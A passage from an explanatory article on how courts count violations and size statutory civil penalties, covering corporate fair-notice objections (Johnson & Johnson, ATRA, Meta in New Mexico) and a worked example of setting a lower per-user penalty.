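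Companies object that they cannot know such a total in advance. Johnson & Johnson (2022) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to consider whether its subsidiary had fair notice of penalties for materials when nobody had proved they reached consumers. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which campaigns to limit lawsuits, complained that the California statutes do not define what counts as one violation. MLex reported that Meta made a similar complaint in New Mexico, saying it learned of the state's $2 billion request only the weekend before lawyers presented it to the jury.

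The objection is fair, but a court can address it without counting only the injured. The $5,000 is a maximum, so a court can count everyone who used B and set a much lower penalty for each. In New Mexico, juror Linda Payton said she thought each child was worth the maximum, Newsday reported. A judge who thought most of the 200,000 adults using B had lost little could set the penalty at $50 each, for a total of $10 million.
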